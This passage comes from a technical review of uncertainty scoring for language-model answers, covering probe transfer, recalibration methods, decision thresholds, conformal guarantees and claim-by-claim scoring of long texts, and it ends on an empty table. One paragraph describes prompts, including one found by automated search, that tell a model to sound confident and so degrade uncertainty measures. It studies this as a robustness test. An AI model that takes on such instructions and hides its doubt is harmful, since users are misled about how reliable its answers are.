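If a probe is better on familiar answers and the sequence probability on unfamiliar ones, a scorer could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues tried this with a method they call Hybrid Back-Off:

1. It measures how far the answer's hidden state lies from the training examples. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training examples vary little in that direction.
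2. It ranks this distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1. The result, R, is near 0 for a typical answer and near 1 for a very unusual one.
3. It converts the SAPLMA and sequence-probability scores to ranks, so that they share a scale.
4. It averages the two ranks. The sequence probability gets a weight of R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and a weight of 1 otherwise. SAPLMA gets the rest.

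An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70 per cent of its score from the sequence probability and 30 per cent from SAPLMA. With R = 0.6, SAPLMA has no influence. The rule gives SAPLMA little weight even for answers from the training distribution, because their R values are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. SAPLMA contributes nothing to the scores of about half of these answers, and its average weight across all of them is about one eighth.

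Even so, the combination beat both of its parts on familiar short answers. For Llama, its PRR was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for SAPLMA and 0.57 for the sequence probability. With training data from nine other datasets, its PRR was 0.61. In the three more distant settings it was exactly 0.57, because the combination had fallen back on the sequence probability. For Gemma-2-9B, the combination did slightly worse than the sequence probability alone when trained on nine other datasets, with a PRR of 0.61 against 0.64.

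The method protects users from a bad probe but doesn't improve the probe. It needs a fallback that works, and it lacks one on the longer answers, where it reached only 0.20 for Llama with the right training data, well below SAPLMA's 0.32. As published, it ranks each score against the whole test set, so it can't score answers as they arrive. A team could probably avoid this by ranking each new score against a stored set of earlier answers.

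### What this implies for LARS

ProbeDrift's main comparison did not include LARS, so applying its findings to LARS is an inference. The inference is plausible because LARS also lost its advantage on GSM8K when the task changed. But its performance fell less than that of some probes, and on average it still equalled the best formula.

LARS may transfer somewhat better than a probe because its inputs are words and probabilities, which mean much the same in any dataset, and it starts from a network pretrained on English. Yaldiz and colleagues also trained it on about 13,000 questions, compared with 1,800 examples in ProbeDrift. However, Stacey and colleagues found that token probabilities were one of the weaker inputs for a trained probe. Simply multiplying those probabilities gave the strongest baseline on short answers, so they contained useful evidence, but the learned way of combining them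 was fragile.

Yaldiz and colleagues did not compare their method with sequence probability, although that comparison is most needed on unfamiliar questions. On SciQ, using sequence probability instead of LNS raised PRR from 0.20 to 0.58, so a method that beats LNS may not beat sequence probability.

### Reports that probes transfer well

Other researchers have reported much better transfer. Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on trained uncertainty methods from 2024 onwards. Thirteen tested some kind of shift, and in seven of those the proposed method had a better average result on unfamiliar data than every baseline.

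The distance between the training data and the test questions explains a good part of the disagreement. Artem Vazhentsev and colleagues, who proposed HUQ-SATMD in 2025, trained it on several datasets and tested it on another. ProbeDrift's setting with nine other datasets follows that design, and there HUQ-SATMD did well for Llama, with a PRR of 0.59. When it was trained only on the medical question set, its PRR fell to −0.14. The favourable report and the failure are both correct because they involve different shifts. A mixture of nine datasets is likely to contain something close to the test questions, while a single dataset often won't.

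Missing baselines explain some of the rest. Four of the seven favourable papers had no strong baseline based on token probabilities, so a method in one of them could beat everything it was compared with after a shift and still do worse than the sequence probability. None of the seven had both such a baseline and a simple probe on a middle layer.

ProbeDrift may be unfair to some methods. Uncertainty heads were designed to judge single claims within a longer text, but Stacey and colleagues used them to score whole answers. They also tested a probe that Oscar Obeso and colleagues had trained on 10,000 examples to flag invented names and other details in long answers. The probe had an average PRR of 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. But the test treated each answer as one such detail, which the probe wasn't designed for. Its PRR was only 0.37 even on TriviaQA, which was part of its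 training data, so this mismatch probably lowered its results.

A different approach also appears to transfer fairly well. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) presents IRIS, a method for judging whether a statement is true. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasons about the statement step by step, then states its confidence as a number. A probe takes the hidden state at the end of this reasoning as input and is trained to predict the stated confidence, so the method needs no true/false labels. When the researchers trained the probe on one topic or source and tested it on another, its accuracy changed by between +6 and −10.5 percentage points. For example, a probe trained on statements about animals correctly classified 91.8 per cent of statements about cities, compared with 93.8 per cent for one trained on cities.

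The change was smaller than in most of ProbeDrift's settings. Every dataset in IRIS poses the same task, and the model has already reached a verdict before the probe reads the hidden state. That state may contain the verdict in much the same form whether the statement is about animals or cities. Accuracy also had less room to fall, since on some datasets even the probe trained on the right data was only 60 to 70 per cent accurate.

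Asking the same model to reason and then say whether the statement was true was again a hard baseline to beat. Without a probe, it scored 92.0 per cent on statements about cities and 80.7 per cent on those about animals, and no transferred probe did better on either. Some transferred probes did beat it on statements about education, by up to about 5 points.

### Typos, chat history and instructions to be confident

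A scorer can also be given familiar questions in an unfamiliar form. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman and colleagues tested how such changes, none of which altered the correct answer, affect the 19 uncertainty methods, including LARS, that they also tested in combination. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K, with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and ran each experiment five times.

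Putting three earlier questions and answers before each question, to imitate a chat, made little difference to most methods, whether the earlier questions were of the same kind or from the other dataset. The clear exception was Attention Score, which analyses the model's attention patterns and so depends directly on the rest of the prompt. Some methods improved. When GPT-4o-mini saw earlier mathematics problems before a new one, measures based on token probabilities ranked its answers better, perhaps because the examples made the form of its answers more regular.

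Typos also did little harm to most methods. The researchers replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted one character at random, then two. One or two wrong letters rarely hide what a trivia question is about, so heavier damage, such as bad transcription of a voice message, might have more effect.

Instructions to be confident did more damage. For Llama-3-8B, the added text was an instruction to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction. For GPT-4o-mini, Bakman and colleagues used an automated search to find a similar prompt, which makes that test closer to a deliberate attack. The ranking of answers got worse on several datasets, and measures based on token probabilities declined most with GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected, presumably because a model's guesses can all be worded firmly and still differ from one sample to the next.

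A company, not just an attacker, might give an instruction of this kind. It might tell its support assistant to sound confident and never hedge because customers prefer it. That could remove words such as "might", which a scorer like LARS can use as a sign of doubt. Labelled answers collected before the change would no longer show how the assistant writes, so the team should at least retest its scorer on a fresh sample. It should also recheck any thresholds, because these can fail after a shift even when the scorer still ranks answers well.

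## From a score to a probability and a decision threshold

A system that shows some answers and withholds others needs more than a good ranking. Suppose showing a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a right one. If an answer has a probability q of being right, showing it costs 9 × (1 − q) on average and withholding it costs q, so the system should show it only if q is above 0.9. With a cost c for showing a wrong answer and d for withholding a right one, the rule is to show the answer if

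q > c / (c + d)

This works only if q is close to the true probability. If just 70 per cent of the answers scored 0.9 are right, the average loss is 2.7 for showing one and 0.7 for withholding it.

A team can also choose a threshold directly from marked answers, for example the lowest one that keeps the error rate among shown answers at 5 per cent. The threshold then needs to give about the same error rate on later questions, which a good AUROC doesn't ensure.

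### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Recalibration fits a function that turns raw scores into probabilities. It requires answers marked right or wrong, preferably ones not used to train the scorer, since a scorer tends to perform better on its training data than on new answers.

Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, puts the raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

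The slope a determines how quickly the probability rises with the score, and b moves all the probabilities up or down. Fitting a and b usually means minimising the same cross-entropy loss used to train LARS. For each answer, the derivative of that loss with respect to b is q − g, where q is the fitted probability and g is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At the best b these derivatives sum to zero, so the average probability equals the share of right answers in the fitting data.

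Temperature scaling has only one number to fit. It divides a logit o by a temperature T, which is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−o/T))

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which helps if the scorer is overconfident in both directions. But temperature scaling can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. If answers scored 0.6 are right only 40 per cent of the time, temperature scaling can't correct them, but Platt scaling can, by lowering b.

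The table applies both methods to three logits, with invented settings.

| Logit | No correction | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Isotonic regression finds the probabilities that fit the marks with the least squared error, provided they never fall as the score rises. It doesn't assume an S-shaped curve. The five answers used earlier to illustrate AUROC have scores of 0.3 (wrong), 0.5 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.8 (right) and 0.9 (right), so their marks in order of score are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third marks are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

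Isotonic regression can fit a curve of almost any rising shape, but it overfits small samples. Here it would give every answer scored 0.8 or higher a probability of 1, based on only two right answers. With a hundred marked answers, Platt scaling is usually the safer choice.

Without answers marked as correct or incorrect, a team can only rescale its uncertainty scores. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, propose an uncertainty measure for models that accept images, sound and video, and test whether it rises linearly with the chance of error. They rescale it to run from 0 to 1 without labels, describe the result as a proxy for the error probability, and suggest Platt scaling when some labels are available.

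### Why the ranking stays the same

AUROC measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. A strictly increasing function h preserves the order of the scores and any ties, so applying it changes neither AUROC nor PRR. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling if its slope a is positive.

Isotonic regression can tie answers by giving different scores the same probability. In the example, it ties the right answer at 0.5 with the wrong one at 0.6, which raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92. That gain comes from testing on the answers used for fitting. On new answers, ties can raise or lower AUROC a little.

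A strictly increasing correction h also doesn't change the trade-off between the share of answers shown and the number of errors among them, because showing the answers with s ≥ t is the same as showing those with h(s) ≥ h(t). Recalibration therefore helps a team find the right threshold, but a poor scorer will let through as many errors as before at any given share of answers shown.

### When accuracy or question type changes

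Cross-entropy training should make a flexible scorer roughly calibrated on data like its training data. But its probabilities depend partly on how often the model was right there. Suppose that accuracy changes from π to π′, while right answers still look like right answers and wrong ones like wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the correct new odds, where odds are q / (1 − q):

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

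In the ensemble study by Chauhan and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 93 per cent of HotpotQA questions and 31 per cent of SimpleQA questions. Under the assumption above, moving a calibrated scorer from HotpotQA to SimpleQA should multiply all odds of a correct answer by 0.034. A score that corresponds to a probability of 0.95 on HotpotQA should correspond to 0.39 on SimpleQA. Since all the odds change by the same factor, the ranking of answers stays the same and AUROC does not detect the loss of calibration.

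A few hundred marked answers are enough to correct this kind of error. Multiplying all odds by a constant changes only b in Platt scaling, so the team needs only an estimate of the new accuracy. The scorer's inputs can also change. Agreement among samples should fall on harder questions and lower the probabilities without any correction, though not necessarily by the right amount.

In the study, the calibration error of LNS depended heavily on how accurate the answers were. Its ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.62 on SimpleQA. The average token probability was high on both datasets, but it was close to the accuracy of the answers only on HotpotQA.

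When the type of question changes, a single correction can fail to calibrate confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that as the number of correct answers to a question rises, models answer more accurately but their estimated confidence falls. For example, a model asked to name a Scandinavian country might give Norway, Sweden and Denmark a third of its probability each. It would always be right, but with a confidence of only 0.33. A correction fitted only on questions with one correct answer wouldn't help, because on those questions a confidence of 0.33 usually does mean that the answer is doubtful. The paper instead adds up the probabilities of several high-confidence answers.

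Yaldiz and colleagues did not test the calibration of LARS, even on data similar to its training data. Its probabilities on such data may be too low because the researchers removed repeated answers from the training set.

### Thresholds that moved between datasets

In the study that tested 19 uncertainty methods under realistic conditions, Bakman and colleagues also examined whether thresholds transfer. They chose each threshold to catch a target share of the wrong answers on 500 marked questions, then checked what share it caught on 1,000 test questions. If a threshold meant to catch 80 per cent of the wrong answers catches 60 per cent, the error is 0.20. Average recall error (ARE) is the mean of these gaps over targets r\* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

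ARE = average of |r\* − r|

Here r is the share of wrong answers caught in the test. The table gives ARE for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over five runs.

| Method | TriviaQA, threshold from TriviaQA | TriviaQA, threshold from Natural Questions | TriviaQA, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
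| MARS | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| Eccentricity | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.061 |
| p(True) | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.179 |
| LARS | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 | 0.025 | 0.395 |

LARS did as well as the formulas when the threshold came from the same dataset. When the threshold came from GSM8K instead, LARS's ARE on TriviaQA rose from 0.048 to 0.289, while MARS's fell from 0.050 to 0.040. The largest possible ARE is 0.5, which occurs when a threshold always catches all the wrong answers or none of them, so LARS's ARE of 0.395 on GSM8K is close to the worst possible value.

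LARS did less badly with Llama-3-8B, where its ARE on TriviaQA rose from 0.035 to 0.130 when the threshold came from GSM8K. Nine of the other 18 methods had higher errors in the same test, including p(True) at 0.255 and SAPLMA at 0.142. Bakman and colleagues name MARS, semantic entropy and Eccentricity as the only methods with consistently low errors, but a version of Eccentricity that scores individual answers also stayed below 0.10 throughout.

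According to the paper's appendix, this LARS was trained on 5,000 samples from GSM8K, 8,000 from TriviaQA and 5,000 from Natural Questions, so unfamiliar questions can't explain its result. The thresholds may even have failed to transfer because LARS was well calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of arithmetic problems and 60 per cent of trivia questions, and a calibrated scorer can tell the two kinds apart. The scorer will give most arithmetic answers a high probability, including many of the wrong ones. A threshold that catches most wrong trivia answers will then miss most wrong arithmetic answers. A threshold set on arithmetic will catch nearly all the wrong trivia answers, but will also withhold many right ones. ARE would be high in both directions, as it was for LARS. Measuring ECE on each dataset would show whether this is the cause or whether LARS was miscalibrated on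 one of them.

ARE depends only on the scores of wrong answers, so it ignores how many right answers a threshold withholds. A scorer that gave every answer a random number would have an ARE near zero, apart from chance variation, because a threshold that caught 80 per cent of the wrong answers on one dataset would catch about 80 per cent on any other. If 30 per cent of answers are wrong, chance variation alone produces an ARE of about 0.03 with these sample sizes. The stability of MARS is useful to a team that can't collect new labels, but it doesn't show that MARS separates right answers from wrong ones well.

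A team with a trained scorer and several kinds of question can set a separate threshold for each kind. If it cares more about the error rate among the answers shown than about the share of all errors caught, it can instead use one threshold on calibrated probabilities.

### The low calibration error of ensembles

The supervised ensembles of Chauhan and colleagues show that a trained scorer can be well calibrated on familiar data. The best of the four ensembles had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 29 of 32 settings, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. Most short-answer tests used about 300 answers per split, which is so few that even a perfectly calibrated scorer would have an ECE of a few hundredths.

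The comparison with single measures is less impressive than the count suggests, because the ensembles learned from correctness labels while the single measures kept their raw values between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on one score is Platt scaling, so the researchers could have recalibrated each single measure with the same labels, which would probably have removed much of the gap.

How an ensemble is trained greatly affects its calibration, even when the ranking is the same. The table shows results for Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA.

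| Ensemble | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.05 |

The weighted average uses weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, chosen to maximise AUROC. This procedure has no mechanism for lowering the scores when most answers are wrong. Logistic regression has a constant term that can lower all the probabilities, and cross-entropy training penalises probabilities that are too high or too low overall.

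Chauhan and colleagues use only AUROC to report how well their ensembles transfer between datasets. One of their transfer pairs was HotpotQA and SimpleQA, between which accuracy falls from 93 to 31 per cent. The ensembles still ranked answers well after transfer, but AUROC measures only ranking, so this result doesn't show that their probabilities were still accurate.

### Calibration within groups

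A scorer can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated on every kind of question, if it is overconfident on some kinds and underconfident on others. In multiple-choice tests of 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates were more reliable in subjects that need reasoning, such as mathematics, than in those that depend more on knowledge, such as law and history. More accurate models weren't necessarily better calibrated. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while Qwen3-235B-A22B was less accurate but gave more reliable estimates. Models in reasoning mode tended to have a lower ECE, mainly because they made fewer highly overconfident predictions.

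Multicalibration requires a scorer to be calibrated within each of several groups, which may overlap. For one group, the error is the sum, over all the score values v that occur in it, of

(share of the group with score v) × (v − share of those answers that are right)²

A common procedure for reducing this error works as follows:

1. Start with any score and a set of marked answers.
2. For every group and score value, compare the score with the share of right answers.
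3. Find the combination where the squared gap, multiplied by the share of all answers affected, is largest.
4. Replace the score there with the observed share, and repeat until every group's error is small enough.

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) argue that grouping by topic isn't enough. In their example, a scorer already multicalibrated by topic rated a set of answers to computer-security questions between 70 and 80 per cent. Its average confidence was 76.1 per cent, and 74.7 per cent of the answers were right, so it looked very well calibrated. A second model then sorted the answers by whether the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers.

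| Written reasoning | Average confidence | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All these answers | 76.1% | 74.7% |

From these figures, about 39 per cent of the answers belong to the first group. Replacing each group's confidence with its observed share of right answers would lower the Brier score for this set from about 0.19 to 0.15 and improve the ranking. The ranking can improve because a correction by group can give different probabilities to two answers with the same score, which Platt scaling cannot do.

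Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with Qwen3-8B on four question sets, including TriviaQA. Adding groups based on the reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 per cent compared with grouping by topic alone, while the calibration error within topics stayed about the same. These groups can help even if the written reasoning does not describe how the model reached its answer, as long as features of the reasoning correlate with errors.

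Using more groups requires more labels and doesn't always help. If a group has 20 labeled answers at some score and half are correct, the standard error of the proportion correct is 0.11. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can improve the Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups don't. For a score based on token probabilities, answer types such as dates and people would be natural groups.

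All the models in these calibration tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that kept errors below 5 per cent on a few hundred marked answers may have done so by luck. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds this way on held-out answers and claims no formal guarantee, for example under distribution shift. Conformal methods add a correction for luck. They work with any score, good or bad, and with data from any distribution, provided that the marked answers and future answers are independent draws from the same source, or at least that their order doesn't matter.

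Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, use a method called Conformal Labeling to decide which machine-made answers to accept from a batch. It compares each new answer with the marked answers known to be wrong. The p-value is roughly the share of those wrong answers that look at least as certain as the new one. Suppose 39 of 199 marked answers are wrong, the batch has 100 new answers, and the target error rate is 5 per cent. After sorting the p-values from lowest to highest, the method accepts the first j answers, for the largest j that satisfies

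j-th p-value ≤ 0.05 × (j / 100) × (200 / 40) = 0.0025 × j

The method can accept 60 answers if the 60th-smallest p-value is at most 0.15. About 20 of the 100 new answers should be wrong, and about 15 per cent of those, or 3, should look certain enough to be accepted, which is 5 per cent of the 60 accepted answers.

In a test on hard mathematics problems with a target error rate of 5 per cent, 4.72 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.32 per cent for a rival method. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions, so a single batch can exceed the target. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the best score to use is the probability that an answer is wrong. Improving the trained scorer would therefore let the method accept more right answers at the same error rate.

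Other methods limit the chance of ending up with a bad threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts conformal risk control, which limits the expected value of a loss, with COIN, which uses an upper confidence bound to limit the error rate of accepted answers with high probability. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests three such bounds. The simplest accepts a threshold only if

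observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) ≤ target

where n is the number of marked answers above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 0.1 and n = 500, the second term is 0.055, so a 10 per cent target requires an observed error rate of at most 4.5 per cent. With fewer than 150 answers, this bound can't certify a 10 per cent target even if every answer is right. The other two bounds often need fewer.

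Some targets are out of reach for any method that withholds a small share of answers. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target is α. Even if every withheld answer were wrong, the system would have to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. In Kotte's tests, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were wrong on 80.4 per cent of Natural Questions on average. A 10 per cent target would require withholding at least 78.2 per cent of the answers. For TriviaQA, the minimum was 37.9 per cent. Kotte marked answers by exact match, which probably overstates the error rate. With targets of up to 20 per cent, the best of the three bounds certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target.

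The conformal guarantee still holds for a trained scorer if the answers used to train it are separate from those used to set the threshold. A team using LARS with a conformal method would therefore need one set of marked answers for training, another for setting the threshold, and a third if it wants to check the result.

The guarantee fails when the new questions come from a different source. In 16 transfers between datasets, all with a model error rate above the target, a fixed threshold missed the target 14 times. Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived didn't help. However, the update rule printed in Kotte's paper lowers the threshold when there are too many errors, which would let more answers through. The code may have the correct sign, since the same method worked well under gradual change, but the result for adaptive thresholds needs checking. Huang and colleagues report that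 Conformal Labeling still worked in their tests of distribution shift, though their theorem doesn't cover such shift.

Even without a shift, the error rate for one group of questions can exceed the limit on the overall rate. If 80 per cent of the accepted answers are trivia with an error rate of 1 per cent, and 20 per cent are medical with an error rate of 21 per cent, the overall rate is 5 per cent. The guarantee also applies to the error rate as measured by the correctness function, so if a judge marks some wrong answers as right, the true error rate can exceed the target.

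## Long answers, reasoning and code

A threshold on one score suits an answer that makes one statement, but a biography may make thirty. If 27 are true and three are false, the whole text is wrong under right-or-wrong grading, as is nearly every biography a model writes. A score of 0.9 would describe the text better, but readers still wouldn't know which three statements to distrust. A long text can also be likely to contain an error even when each claim is reliable. If each of thirty claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true and the errors are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

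The token probabilities of a long text also reflect many choices unrelated to truth, such as whether to mention someone's childhood before their career. This may be why sequence probability did no better than chance at ranking the longer answers that Stacey and colleagues tested. Trained probes did little better when their training data came from a different source.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

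Researchers therefore often split a long answer into claims and score each one. Bakman and colleagues did so in their study of 19 uncertainty methods. One of their examples is a biography of the American actor Andrew Shue by Llama-3-8B, which they split into 25 claims, including his date of birth and the name of his wife. The full procedure has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims that make sense on their own, replacing "he" with "Andrew Shue".
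2. A language model writes a question that each claim answers, such as "When was Andrew Shue born?" Some versions skip this step.
3. An uncertainty method scores the claim.
4. To test the scores, researchers compare each claim with a reference and mark it right or wrong.

Each step adds its own errors. Bakman and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini split every text twice, because the first pass often left several claims in one sentence. Even so, one of the 25 items states that an injury forced Shue to retire from professional soccer in 1994, which combines an injury, a retirement and a year. Other items overlap: two state that he is or was a producer, and three concern his part in the film *Mallrats*. If he wasn't in the film, the test counts one mistake three times.

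Splitting an answer into claims also hides contradictions between them. In the biography, Shue plays in Major League Soccer and then retires in 1994, but the league's first season was in 1996. A method that scores the two claims separately can't take the conflict into account.

A good question has the claim as its answer and few other possible answers. In one of the examples Bakman and colleagues gave the model to imitate, the claim that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War becomes a question about his most significant historical contribution, but "ending slavery" would be an equally good answer. Another example asks whether stock market speculation contributed to the Great Depression, which reveals the claim and encourages the model to agree.

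Scoring adds the uncertainty method's own errors. These may be larger than usual because the method scores sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote while splitting the text, and the answering model might never have worded them that way.

The last step is difficult because not every claim has a reference answer. Bakman and colleagues used SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), in which a language model searches Google and checks whether the results support a claim. They counted unsupported claims as wrong. A true claim about an obscure person can fail this test because the search finds nothing, and the answering model is also likely to be uncertain about obscure people. The uncertainty method then looks better than it is, as with the length bias of ROUGE-L.

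### Three ways to put a claim to a scorer

Most uncertainty methods need a question and an answer. Bakman and colleagues tested three ways of supplying them for a claim, here with Shue's date of birth:

| Adaptation | Question | Answer to score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue. | the claim about his date of birth |
| New question | When was Andrew Shue born? | the same claim |
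| New question, fresh answer | When was Andrew Shue born? | whatever the model now replies |

The first adaptation is the simplest, but a model asked for a biography is more likely to begin with Shue's profession than with a date of birth, so the claim can have a low probability even if it is true. A specific question removes that problem. The fresh answer also removes the problem of borrowed wording, because its tokens and probabilities come from the answering model itself. If the fresh answer disagrees with the claim, the method ignores the score and gives the claim a high uncertainty.

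Bakman and colleagues tested the adaptations on 50 biographies and on 50 questions about other subjects, such as chemistry, gaming and geography. The fresh answer generally worked best and the original prompt worst. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always worked better than writing only one. Averaging also worked better overall than taking the lowest or highest of the five scores. PRR was higher on the biographies than on the broader questions, but both were clearly below the PRR for short answers.

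The gain from fresh answers may come partly from the comparison with the claim, which works much like sampling a second answer and checking for agreement. Running that comparison alone, without any uncertainty score, would be a useful control. The paper's formula also sets the penalty for disagreement to infinity, so one mismatch in five would make the average infinite. A working program would need a large finite penalty instead, and its size would determine how much one mismatch counts.

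This method takes a lot of computation. Llama-3-8B's biographies contained about 35 claims each, so asking five questions per claim means writing and answering about 175 questions per biography, then comparing each answer with its claim. Sampling five extra answers per question would add almost 900 answers.

In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz and colleagues report how LARS and other methods ranked the claims in 50 biographies. They don't specify which adaptation they used, although the paper's code examples use fresh answers. The table compares AUROC on these claims with AUROC on TriviaQA. For stated confidence, the model gives a number from 0 to 100.

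| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | Biographies, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini | Biographies, GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.677 | 0.852 | 0.640 |
| MARS | 0.763 | 0.660 | 0.792 | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.682 | 0.813 | 0.681 |
| Eccentricity | 0.809 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.671 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.698 | 0.836 | 0.717 |

LARS had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA for both models, but on the biographies it ranked eighth of fifteen methods for Llama-3-8B and eleventh of twelve for GPT-4o-mini. Its lead over MARS fell from 0.10 to 0.02 for Llama, and for GPT-4o-mini it scored below MARS. The AUROC of SAPLMA, the other trained method, fell from 0.850 to 0.651. Both were trained on short answers to trivia and arithmetic questions, so the biographies were a new task, and their claims were marked using web searches instead of reference answers.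 A scorer trained on marked claims might do much better.

Gaps of 0.02 between methods could easily be due to chance, so their exact order deserves little weight. There are well over a thousand claims per model, but they come from only 50 biographies, and claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

Pooling the claims could also let a method get a fair AUROC just by giving high scores to every claim about a famous person and low scores to every claim about an obscure one. Such a method would be useless for finding the mistakes in a single biography. Computing AUROC within each biography would test for this.

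### Ensembles over claims

Chauhan and colleagues asked four commercial models for a paragraph of facts about each of 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. The paragraphs averaged about 32 claims, or roughly 16,000 river claims and 2,700 mushroom claims per model. To score the claims without writing any questions, they sampled ten more paragraphs from each prompt and checked which of the ten supported each claim.

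The simplest measure from this comparison is degree centrality, the average probability that a sampled paragraph supports the claim. If seven of ten other paragraphs about the Danube clearly state that it rises in the Black Forest and three don't mention its source, that claim scores about 0.7. Other measures treat claims and paragraphs as points in a network, with a line wherever a paragraph supports a claim, and score each claim by its position in the network. The ensembles combine these measures with the model's own judgement of each claim, but don't use the paragraph's token probabilities.

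The table gives the results for rivers.

| Model | Claims marked correct | AUROC, best single measure | AUROC, best ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 48% | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On mushrooms, the best ensembles scored between 0.67 and 0.74, at most about 0.02 above the best single measure.

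The AUROC may be low partly because a paragraph has room for only some of the facts about a river. A true but minor detail can be missing from the other ten paragraphs because the model picked different details, and the detail then scores as low as an invented one. Asking a direct question about each claim avoids this.

The marking may matter even more. Chauhan and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if the river's Wikipedia article supported it. It seems unlikely that more than half of what Gemini-2.5-Pro writes about large rivers is false, so many of the rejected claims may be true statements that the article leaves out. Suppose a measure has a real AUROC of 0.90, and half of the claims marked wrong are in fact true. In half of the pairs, the measure would be comparing two true claims and could do no better than chance, so its measured AUROC would be

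0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

Nobody knows the actual share for these data. Having people check a few hundred of the rejected claims would give an estimate.

The ensembles were much better at calibration than at ranking. On rivers, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.03 for both Gemini models and for GPT-4o, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for degree centrality. Calibrated claim scores are useful even when they can't identify the false claims, because summing 1 − q over the claims in a paragraph estimates how many would fail the check. An editor could use that total to decide which paragraphs to check first.

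### Long working, short result

A model that solves a mathematics problem step by step also writes a long text, but usually only the final result counts. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. If the model writes that half of 48 is 26, it will then add 48 and 26 and give 74 as the total. The probability of "74" can be close to 1, because it follows from the line before. The only sign of uncertainty may be a low probability for "26", many tokens earlier.

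The weaknesses of the simple formulas get worse in long solutions. If 300 tokens each have a probability of 0.97, LNS is 0.970, and changing one of them to 0.30 lowers it only to 0.966. The same change lowers the product of the probabilities by more than two thirds, but a correct solution of 350 tokens at 0.97 each has a lower product still. The minimum token probability would detect the 0.30 token, but a long correct solution is also likely to contain an improbable token.

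The probability that matters is that of the result over all the workings that could lead to it:

P(result) = sum over workings of P(working) × P(result given that working)

The token probability of the final number measures only how likely that number is given the one working that precedes it. A model can't list every possible working, but sampling ten and counting how many reach 72 gives an estimate of that answer's overall probability. If six do, the estimate is 0.6, even if the final number had a token probability of 0.99 in each of them. This requires generating ten full workings.

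Chauhan and colleagues' results for Gemini-2.5-Pro on OpenR1-Math fit this explanation. The table gives AUROC. Agreement here measures how rarely ten sampled answers contradict the original.

| Measure | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
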